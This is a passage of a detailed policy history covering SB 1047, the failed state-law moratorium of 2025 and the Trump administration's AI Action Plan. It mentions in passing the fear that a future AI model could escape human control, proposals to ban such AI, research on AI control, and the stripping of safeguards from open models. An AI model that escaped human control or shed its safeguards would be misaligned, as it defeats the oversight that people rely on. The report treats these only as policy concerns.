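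Midha predicted that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed". Much of this dispute concerned the shutdown duty, since developers cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded. Wiener wrote that he had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. The June text was less clear, because one clause limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" but an adjacent clause mentioned covered models without that limit, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out. The final text added the limit to the adjacent clause.

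Even after that amendment, the bill could still restrict open-source developers, because it prohibited the release of a model if it, or altered copies of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings cites evidence that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a developer of an open model could not rely on safeguards alone. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might have had to keep it closed. The bill might therefore have ended the open release of the most dangerous models, which was more or less its purpose. It would not have ended open-source AI, because developers could still have openly released models of any size that lacked such abilities.

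Lofgren's claim that the bill required companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist was also too strong. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, quoted in Lovely's *Lies and deception*, replied that guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Gandhi was a co-sponsor and Lovely is openly hostile to the investors' campaign, but the final text supports the second point, since it required developers only to "consider" the guidance.

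### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic did not support the original bill. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly for changes that would have turned it from a set of rules into a system of deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what the plan contained. A developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. Anthropic also wanted to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, along with the references to perjury and the identity checks on cloud customers, and to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting an incident.

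The legislature accepted much of this. It removed the division and the perjury provision from the bill, narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and replaced a promise of "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with the established legal standard of reasonable care. It kept the identity checks and the 72-hour deadline. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

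Most of Anthropic's requests would have lowered the cost of complying with SB 1047 for every developer it covered. Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, and a company that expects a law to entrench it might well ask for the law to suit its own practices, but Google and OpenAI had similar plans. The amendments also left the state with less power to act before a disaster, which safety advocates had reason to regret.

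Anthropic believed the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process. The amendments were a fair test of that idea, and most of the leading opponents did not change their minds. Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo praised the changes but still wanted the bill rejected. OpenAI announced its opposition after the amendments. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* raised a new objection, that the legislature had reduced a promised public computing cluster for researchers to a feasibility study.

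### Votes and polls

Legislators were much less divided over SB 1047 than the public argument suggested. The state Senate passed an early version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the final version on August 28. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 16 in the article and 41 to 9 in a caption.

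Both sides published polls that favored them. In July, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants regulation to prevent AI catastrophes, found 59 percent of respondents in favor of the bill and 20 percent against. In August, a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. The Chamber's question, printed in full in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), included the claim that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "orders from state bureaucrats", but no argument for the bill. Small start-ups were exempt in practice, so the question misdescribed the bill. The American Prospect reported that Wiener said the question concerned "a made-up bill".

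In September the institute wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. Their wording gave arguments from both sides, including the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against among 1,018 likely voters. This is the best of the polls because an opponent of the bill helped write it. Even so, people who first hear of a bill in a survey may not hold their opinions firmly.

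Answers about who should regulate AI also depended on the wording. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent preferred federal regulation and 25 percent preferred state regulation. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His concern that the bill might miss dangerous models differed from the main argument of the investors' campaign. Andreessen Horowitz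 had feared that it would cover too many developers.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "A California-only approach may well be warranted". This contradicted OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to the federal government. In the 30 days before the veto, he had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills addressing what he described as specific, known risks. California's politicians and many of its companies could accept a good deal of AI regulation, so general hostility to AI laws cannot explain the veto of SB 1047.

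It is harder to tell whether lobbying decided the outcome. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, credits Andreessen Horowitz with a "winning crusade". Newsom opens his veto message by boasting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor who values that would listen to warnings that they might leave. His criticism of the bill's thresholds may also have been sincere. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as much narrower than SB 1047.

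### The investors and Trump

While the California bill was before the Assembly, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced that they would support Donald Trump for president. They explained why on their podcast on July 16, 2024. Their essay *The Little Tech Agenda*, published earlier that month, had already set out what they wanted from politicians. It accused the government of four things: attacking cryptocurrency companies through investigations and prosecutions, preparing to do the same to AI, preventing large companies from buying start-ups, and planning to tax unrealized capital gains.

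The founders spent a good deal of the podcast on cryptocurrency, saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission was punishing firms without giving them clear rules. Biden had also proposed that people with more than $100 million pay a minimum tax on their gains, including the rise in value of shares they had not sold. Andreessen called the proposed tax the final straw, and the founders argued that it would destroy venture capital. They also objected to Biden's order on AI and to the idea that government might restrict new models to a few large companies.

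Their spending also favored cryptocurrency over AI. Andreessen Horowitz put tens of millions of dollars into cryptocurrency super PACs during the 2024 campaign, far more than the founders gave to help Trump, and had no comparable committee for AI. On this evidence, AI regulation was one reason they backed Trump, but it mattered less to them than cryptocurrency and taxes.

Andreessen later gave AI a larger role in his explanation for endorsing Trump. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden officials had said at meetings in May that the government would control AI through two or three companies, and that founding AI start-ups was pointless. He called the meetings horrifying and said they had led him and his co-founder to endorse Trump. If that is accurate, policies that safety advocates had encouraged helped push two rich investors toward the Republicans. But he gave this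 account after the election, when he was advising Trump's team, and in July he had named the tax as decisive.

The wider shift of technology money to Trump was not a movement against AI safety. Elon Musk, who became Trump's largest donor, publicly supported SB 1047. Horowitz told his employees in October that he would also donate to support Kamala Harris, an old friend. Two Democrats, Pelosi and Lofgren, opposed SB 1047.

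In December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order and before any of these endorsements, Trump promised to cancel it. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge. It said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and promised development based on free speech and human flourishing instead. Like Cruz's letter earlier that year, the platform criticized two kinds of AI policy together. Its complaint about ideology concerned bias and speech, while its complaint about innovation could apply to the reporting rule for frontier models.

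JD Vance, then an Ohio senator and formerly a venture capitalist, added the charge of regulatory capture. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July, days before Trump chose him as his running mate, he said that executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to warn of terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and he worried that the resulting rules would benefit those companies at consumers' expense. Altman's 2023 testimony fits that description, but in the summer of 2024 most of the large companies were lobbying against SB 1047, a safety bill. Vance also distrusted big companies because he saw left-wing bias in their models, and in March he had argued for open-source AI as a remedy.

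### The repeal and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's order and 77 other presidential actions on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The new order made sustaining American "global AI dominance" national policy and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. In the meantime, officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy.

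The repeal freed private companies from fewer obligations than either side's language suggested. The main duties that lapsed were reporting requirements for large training runs and computing clusters, which the Commerce Department had only begun to implement. It had run a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule that would have required regular reports, but never finalized it.

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, many of which had already finished their tasks. Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI stayed in force until the White House replaced them in April. The AI Safety Institute survived because it did not depend on the order to exist, and companies could still voluntarily give it models to test. Losing a president who was willing to make voluntary commitments mandatory mattered more to safety advocates than losing the order.

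Vance, now vice president, set out the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that safety concerns would not all disappear. He mainly criticized European regulation of technology companies, ideological bias and censorship, and he promised that AI would help American workers. He also repeated his argument from the previous July, urging governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules.

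The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI and contained little about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to the security risks of advanced AI.

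## May to July 2025: the moratorium on state AI laws fails in the Senate

With Biden's order revoked and no federal statute expected soon, safety advocates' main hope for binding rules on frontier models was the states. In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The moratorium's opponents had hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in their campaign against it.

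### Origins and supporters

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed the idea in May 2024 in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He complained about Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the governor had signed twelve days earlier, and about SB 1047, which was moving through the California legislature. He wanted Congress to temporarily block new AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability, along with state laws that interfered with a national market. The moratorium would also have covered new federal rules, and he expected exceptions for traditional state subjects such as education, insurance and law enforcement. One of his precedents was a 1998 ban on discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, which Congress later made permanent.

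*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) recommended the moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. Thierer wrote that it should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as his example. Legislators had introduced similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and he warned that a wave of such laws would be devastating. Laws like Colorado's were second on his list of those to block. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had said in March that the country could not beat China if it regulated like Europe or California. His staff published the first text of the moratorium on May 11.

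According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it. *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) listed both Altman and Andreessen as supporters, though they had disagreed about regulation in 2023.

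Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Amodei criticized it in the *New York Times*. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* mentioned reports that this had annoyed the White House. Trump never commented specifically on the proposal, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). At least one prominent Democrat, Colorado governor Jared Polis, supported the moratorium. He had signed his state's AI law with misgivings and wanted Congress to suspend state laws for several years while it wrote a national one, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

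### The patchwork argument

Supporters made the usual case for a single national rule and added that a patchwork of state laws would hurt small companies most, because they cannot afford the lawyers. Thierer's best evidence was that state bills used terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" inconsistently, and that many even defined artificial intelligence differently. A start-up that sells hiring software in ten states might have to decide ten times whether its product counts as AI and whether the start-up or its customer is responsible for testing it. Thierer did not estimate what this would cost.

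He relied more on the number of bills. He counted more than 700 federal and state proposals in May 2024, and more than 900 AI-related bills introduced in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. By late May 2025 he was citing more than 1,000. These figures are a poor measure of the burden on companies, because most bills never pass and the May 2024 figure included more than 100 bills in Congress, which a ban on state laws would not have affected. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws were in force.

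Many of those laws also had little to do with AI companies. PolitiFact sorted a National Conference of State Legislatures database and found that most enacted laws concerned health care, government, crime, employment, elections or the courts. For example, ten state laws requiring labels on political advertisements made with AI would add ten to the count but no new requirements for a company that makes hospital software.

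The patchwork argument applies less well to frontier safety laws than to laws on hiring or privacy. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for everyone. Thierer also warned the House about this, calling it the "Sacramento Effect". But this is a complaint about one state having too much power over the others, and Congress could address it with a single federal standard for frontier models.

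In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the journalist Lichfield (2025) accepted part of the case for the moratorium. He thought rules on how companies develop AI might well burden small developers and favor the giants, and he could support a narrow pause on them. But most state laws limited how people use AI, and he compared these to speed limits rather than rules about which cars Ford may build. He argued that states already have different building codes and road rules, and that letting them try different AI laws might teach Congress what works. Supporters of the moratorium argued that existing law already forbids most harmful uses. Lichfield agreed that it forbids racial discrimination in hiring but doubted that old laws would cover every harm a new technology made possible.

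Another argument for the pause resembled the charge of regulatory capture. DeepLearning.AI's *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation* argued that lobbyists find it easiest to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and few people can check alarming claims about it, and that a pause would give regulators time to learn which risks were realistic. This would justify delaying rules based on speculation, but it has little bearing on laws against fake pornography, because that harm is already familiar.

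### What the House text would have blocked

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Its moratorium would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included software whose scores, classifications or recommendations materially influence a human decision. States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose was to help people adopt AI, laws that applied equally to other technologies, and provisions with criminal penalties. The committee had added the exemption for criminal penalties shortly before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

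Under this test, Illinois could not have enforced a 2024 law that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and requires them to tell employees when they use it for employment decisions. The moratorium would have applied because software companies sell such tools across state lines, and the law singles out AI, does not promote its adoption, and is not a criminal provision. Illinois could still have enforced its older ban on discrimination in hiring, which applies whether or not an employer uses software. In practice, the state would have lost its notice requirement and its explicit rule against discriminatory uses of AI.

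Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated 16 enacted state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. Nine of them show the range:

| Subject | Law | Likely to be void? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Illinois: no discriminatory use of AI by employers | Likely |
| Bias in important decisions | Colorado: reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Likely |
| Consumer information | Utah: some businesses must disclose use of generative AI | Likely |
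| Training data | California: developers must describe the data they used | Likely |
| Privacy | Texas: right to opt out of automated profiling | Possible |
| Children | New York: limits on addictive social media feeds | Possible |
| Performers | Tennessee: no unauthorized imitation of a voice | Possible |
| Elections | Wisconsin: labels on AI-made political advertisements | Possible |
| Government | New Hampshire: limits on state agencies' use of AI | Unlikely |

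Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void six of the 16 laws, might void eight and would probably spare two. None of the 16 regulated frontier models to address catastrophic risk. The closest was a California law that requires yearly studies of the threat generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. It binds state agencies and was one of the two laws Haykel expected to survive.

Haykel worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigned against the moratorium, and had reason to choose popular laws. So did Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Her list, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, also covered rent-setting software and sexually explicit deepfakes and, like Haykel's, contained no law on catastrophic risk. Cantwell read the moratorium more broadly than Haykel and thought it would block New Hampshire's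 rules when state agencies bought commercial AI. The preference for popular laws does not explain why both lists lacked safety laws, because no state had yet enacted one like SB 1047. The moratorium would have affected safety policy by stopping pending bills, such as New York's RAISE Act.

Safety advocates' influence was therefore one target of the moratorium, but probably not the main one. Thierer put frontier laws first, and his 2024 article blamed state proposals on "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots". But a ban aimed only at frontier laws would have been short and easy to write. Lichfield pointed out that the House text went much further than Thierer's original idea. It reached hiring, privacy and possibly social media feeds, where companies like Meta had other interests to protect. Supporters may have asked for more than they expected to get, but even then they chose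 to put political effort into blocking laws that safety advocates had not written.

### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. The Byrd rule excludes from such bills any provisions that don't affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to their purpose. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would almost certainly have broken this rule, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued.

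Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, published a version on June 5 that made the ban a condition for federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a $42 billion program for building broadband networks. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a later version applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund. An equal split among states would have reduced the stake from about $840 million per state to $10 million. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided on June 27 that the narrower version could stay in the bill.

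Opponents doubted that the amount at stake had shrunk so much. LawAI read the text to mean that a state that took any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, even by accident, could also lose its earlier broadband grants. Supporters answered that the condition applied only to money committed after the bill passed, and that the government had already committed the original funds. Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* replied that the drafters had left out a single cross-reference to the new fund that could have settled the matter.

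The new design also did less to block the laws that worried Thierer most. A state could refuse the money and keep regulating, and California could afford to do that more easily than a poor rural state. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, objected that the moratorium would therefore fail to stop large progressive states from regulating AI.

### The Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the moratorium because it could block state laws that protect children and musicians, such as Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which forbids imitating a person's voice without permission. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. She dropped her plan to remove the whole provision. Transformer's *Who really won the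 moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also hoped Cruz would help get her Kids Online Safety Act through his committee.

The exemptions came with a proviso that the laws must not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Late that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in LawAI's *The AI Moratorium* that the proviso would probably defeat the exemptions. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so almost all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. A comma before the proviso suggested that it applied to every kind of law on the exempt list, not only the last. Even if judges eventually upheld the exemptions, companies could have sued to stop enforcement in the meantime. The R Street Institute defended the compromise in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, saying it simply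 named some kinds of law that would stay exempt.

More than 130 child-safety, consumer and other groups sent senators a letter making the same point as LawAI. The conservative activist Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon told their audience that tech lobbyists had put in a huge loophole. Cruz would not take the phrase out, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and on Monday Blackburn abandoned the deal. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

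### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on Tuesday, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the larger bill, cast the only vote against it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

A few hours earlier the result had looked close. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, so even if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, the amendment needed four Republicans, because a 50 to 50 tie would defeat it. After Blackburn withdrew from the deal, a reporter quoted by Mowshowitz counted three likely Republican opponents of the moratorium, while Davis insisted there were more. The real dispute therefore concerned perhaps half a dozen senators, although 52 Republicans ultimately voted against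 the moratorium.

Once Cruz expected to lose, he and his allies had nothing to gain from making colleagues defend an unpopular provision in public. Neil Chilson, a supporter of the moratorium at the libertarian Abundance Institute, said senators had arranged the lopsided vote to save face. Republican senators could also give up a ban on state AI laws much more easily than Trump's tax cuts, which were in the same bill. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50 with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. The House was equally tight, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had promised to vote against the bill if it came back with the moratorium.

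### Who defeated it

Opponents of the ban had many reasons. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had written to Congress against it. Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, opposed it on states' rights grounds. Forty state attorneys general, including Republicans, also objected. Some Republican senators came from states with useful AI laws or feared for their states' broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Others worried about deepfakes and jobs.

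Parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove the provision. More than 140 organizations, including labor unions and universities, had signed an open letter in May warning that companies could harm society without facing consequences. Populist conservatives had the closest access to Trump. Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for monopolies and said he had texted the president to urge him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. A week later, Blackburn published an article titled *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*.

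Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat on China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to impose "woke AI". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he left out the many Republican officials who opposed the moratorium. Its account of his complaint also mentions no AI safety group, although Cruz had attacked RAND over its links to effective altruism the year before.

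Safety groups took part in the campaign against the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said it had helped to organize the letter from more than 130 groups and another from 260 state legislators, gathered over 25,000 petitions and held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers. ARI was describing its own success, but others also credited safety groups. IAPP traced Blackburn's reversal to the letter from the 130 groups. Transformer reported that campaigners took LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of LawAI, ARI and the youth group Encode. However, an associate of Bannon credited Bannon's show, and both Bannon and Davis had reportedly been calling Blackburn's office.

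The safety groups probably mattered most in the last two days, when LawAI quickly explained a flaw in the text to people who cared about child safety and music. Other lawyers might have found the flaw too, since the disputed words were in plain view. The politicians who voted against the moratorium had other concerns. Blackburn had accepted a five-year ban that would still have blocked laws like SB 1047, and she withdrew her support only when she doubted that it protected the laws she cared about. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to such safety laws would have passed. Mowshowitz, who fears an AI catastrophe, came to a similar view. He presumed that such fears had influenced people in the background, but the podcaster Joe Rogan was almost the only opponent he had heard express them.

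Within days of the defeat, Guthrie said he would look for another way to override state laws. Later in July, the administration tried to use federal funding against state AI rules through its AI Action Plan, and a new attempt in Congress and the December 2025 order followed. Blackburn's quarrel with Cruz also hurt her side. IAPP reported that leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with her, and that her bills to protect children and performers had become much less likely to advance.

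## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan kept and dropped

On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which the president had ordered in January. The plan has 30 short sections on subjects from power lines to fake evidence in court, each listing recommended actions for federal agencies. It made no law and committed no money. Its main aim was American dominance in AI. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction, which repeated Vance's argument from Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

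### What the plan reversed

Congress had refused to stop states from enforcing AI laws, so the administration turned to funding it already controlled. The plan recommended that agencies with discretionary funds for AI consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The same section promised not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws", but did not explain how to distinguish these from burdensome ones.

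Under a strict reading, the funding provision threatened some state laws more than others. A state with tight limits on medical software might lose a federal grant for AI in hospitals, while a law that made frontier developers publish safety plans would hardly affect that grant. But "climate" is a vague word, and an agency could use it to count any AI law against a state. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission to find out whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work.

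Two other provisions dealt mainly with consumer protection and bias. One called for a review of every Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation opened under Biden, to make sure none relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". Officials would also reconsider the commission's final orders and court settlements, whatever their date. Under the other provision, NIST, the federal standards agency, was to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The plan did not call for removing anything about catastrophic risk.

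Trump signed three executive orders the same day, including one against "woke AI". The government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures.

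The order was milder than its title suggested. It applied only to federal purchases, allowed exceptions for national security systems, and said that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate what private customers buy. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance, which had to let companies meet the neutrality principle through disclosure. For example, a company that had instructed its model to avoid certain political topics could probably comply by showing the agency the instruction. If a company broke the terms and did not fix the problem, the agency could cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model. The administration was willing to demand documents about political bias as a condition of a sale. Safety advocates had long wanted developers to disclose their instructions and test results too, though for a different purpose.

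### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Seven weeks before the plan, the government renamed its office for testing advanced models. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. This described the institute poorly, since it had no regulatory power and tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

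CAISI stayed within NIST and continued much of the earlier work. It would still write voluntary guidelines, sign agreements with companies and test models for abilities that threaten national security. It also became the industry's main contact in the government and took on the job of opposing burdensome foreign regulation. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and check the adversaries' systems for backdoors. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a shift of focus toward the potential of commercial AI.

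CAISI's new mandate was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model will escape human control than that a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, so a strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude the danger that many safety advocates fear most. But the listed risks are only examples, and the statement does not forbid tests for early signs of such behavior.

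Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that the government was giving up long-term risk reduction and public accountability for speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that the core mission continued under a new name. ARI had asked the White House to strengthen the institute, so it had a reason to emphasize continuity. Still, the July plan mostly supports its reading. Eleven of the plan's 30 sections assign work to CAISI. One of these tasks, checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, is political, but most of the others concern testing and security.

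### Requests and results

The White House had asked the public for advice early in 2025, and NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. In one of them, OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies voluntarily share information about their models' risks and abilities in return for federal protection from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. It specifically asked for relief from state rules on "frontier model security" and gave SB 1047 as its example, although Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier. Google also asked the government to preempt state rules on frontier AI development, according to TechTarget. Both companies were objecting to the kind of law that safety advocates wanted, not only to laws like Colorado's on discrimination.

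The plan gave them neither the preemption of state laws nor the protection from liability they had asked for. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state laws. OpenAI did better on the AI Safety Institute, which it had suggested "reimagining" as a single "front door" to the government that would also check foreign models for backdoors. The new mandate of CAISI, the institute's successor, closely matches this proposal, but officials worried about China might have had the same idea independently.

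*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarized Andreessen Horowitz's requests for federal leadership in regulating AI models, support for open-source models, and laws against harmful uses of AI instead of rules on how companies develop it. The plan included a section in favor of open models. It followed the firm's argument about harmful uses less closely. That argument depended on officials enforcing existing consumer protection law, but the plan proposed to relax enforcement by the FTC, which enforces much of that law.

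Anthropic (2025) asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and help AI companies protect themselves from spies. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027 and much wider use of AI in federal offices, which would help any company that sells frontier models. It wrote that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks, but that the government first needed the capacity to judge that evidence.

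The safety groups' requests ranged from modest to drastic. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, wanted standards for testing dangerous abilities. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) also advised officials to prepare reporting and oversight rules in case they became necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) focused on biological and cyber weapons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* called for stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers and checks on the location of exported chips. The Future of Life Institute had organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Its demands, set out in Van Beek's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), included a moratorium on AI that might escape human control.

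| Request | What the plan recommended |
|---|---|
| Keep or strengthen the AI Safety Institute (Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation) | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers |
| Standards for measuring dangerous abilities (METR) | Research on evaluation; guidelines for federal agencies |
| Better security at AI companies (Anthropic, METR) | Government help against hackers and insider threats |
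| Location checks on advanced chips (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Van Beek) | Agencies explore such checks |
| Reporting duties for frontier developers (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) | None |
| Mandatory off-switches; a moratorium on uncontrollable AI (Van Beek) | None |
| A whistleblower program for the AI industry (Van Beek) | None |

The plan also included a research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control of AI systems, and robustness against people who try to make them misbehave. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead it. The plan acknowledged that experts often cannot explain a model's output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

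The plan's strictest safety rule concerned biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The White House wanted to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. It also wanted suppliers to share data so that a suspicious customer rejected by one company could not order from another. The provisions on incident response were weaker. They added AI to the government's existing plans for cyberattacks and encouraged people to share information about vulnerabilities, but they did not require developers to report incidents, as SB 1047 would have done.

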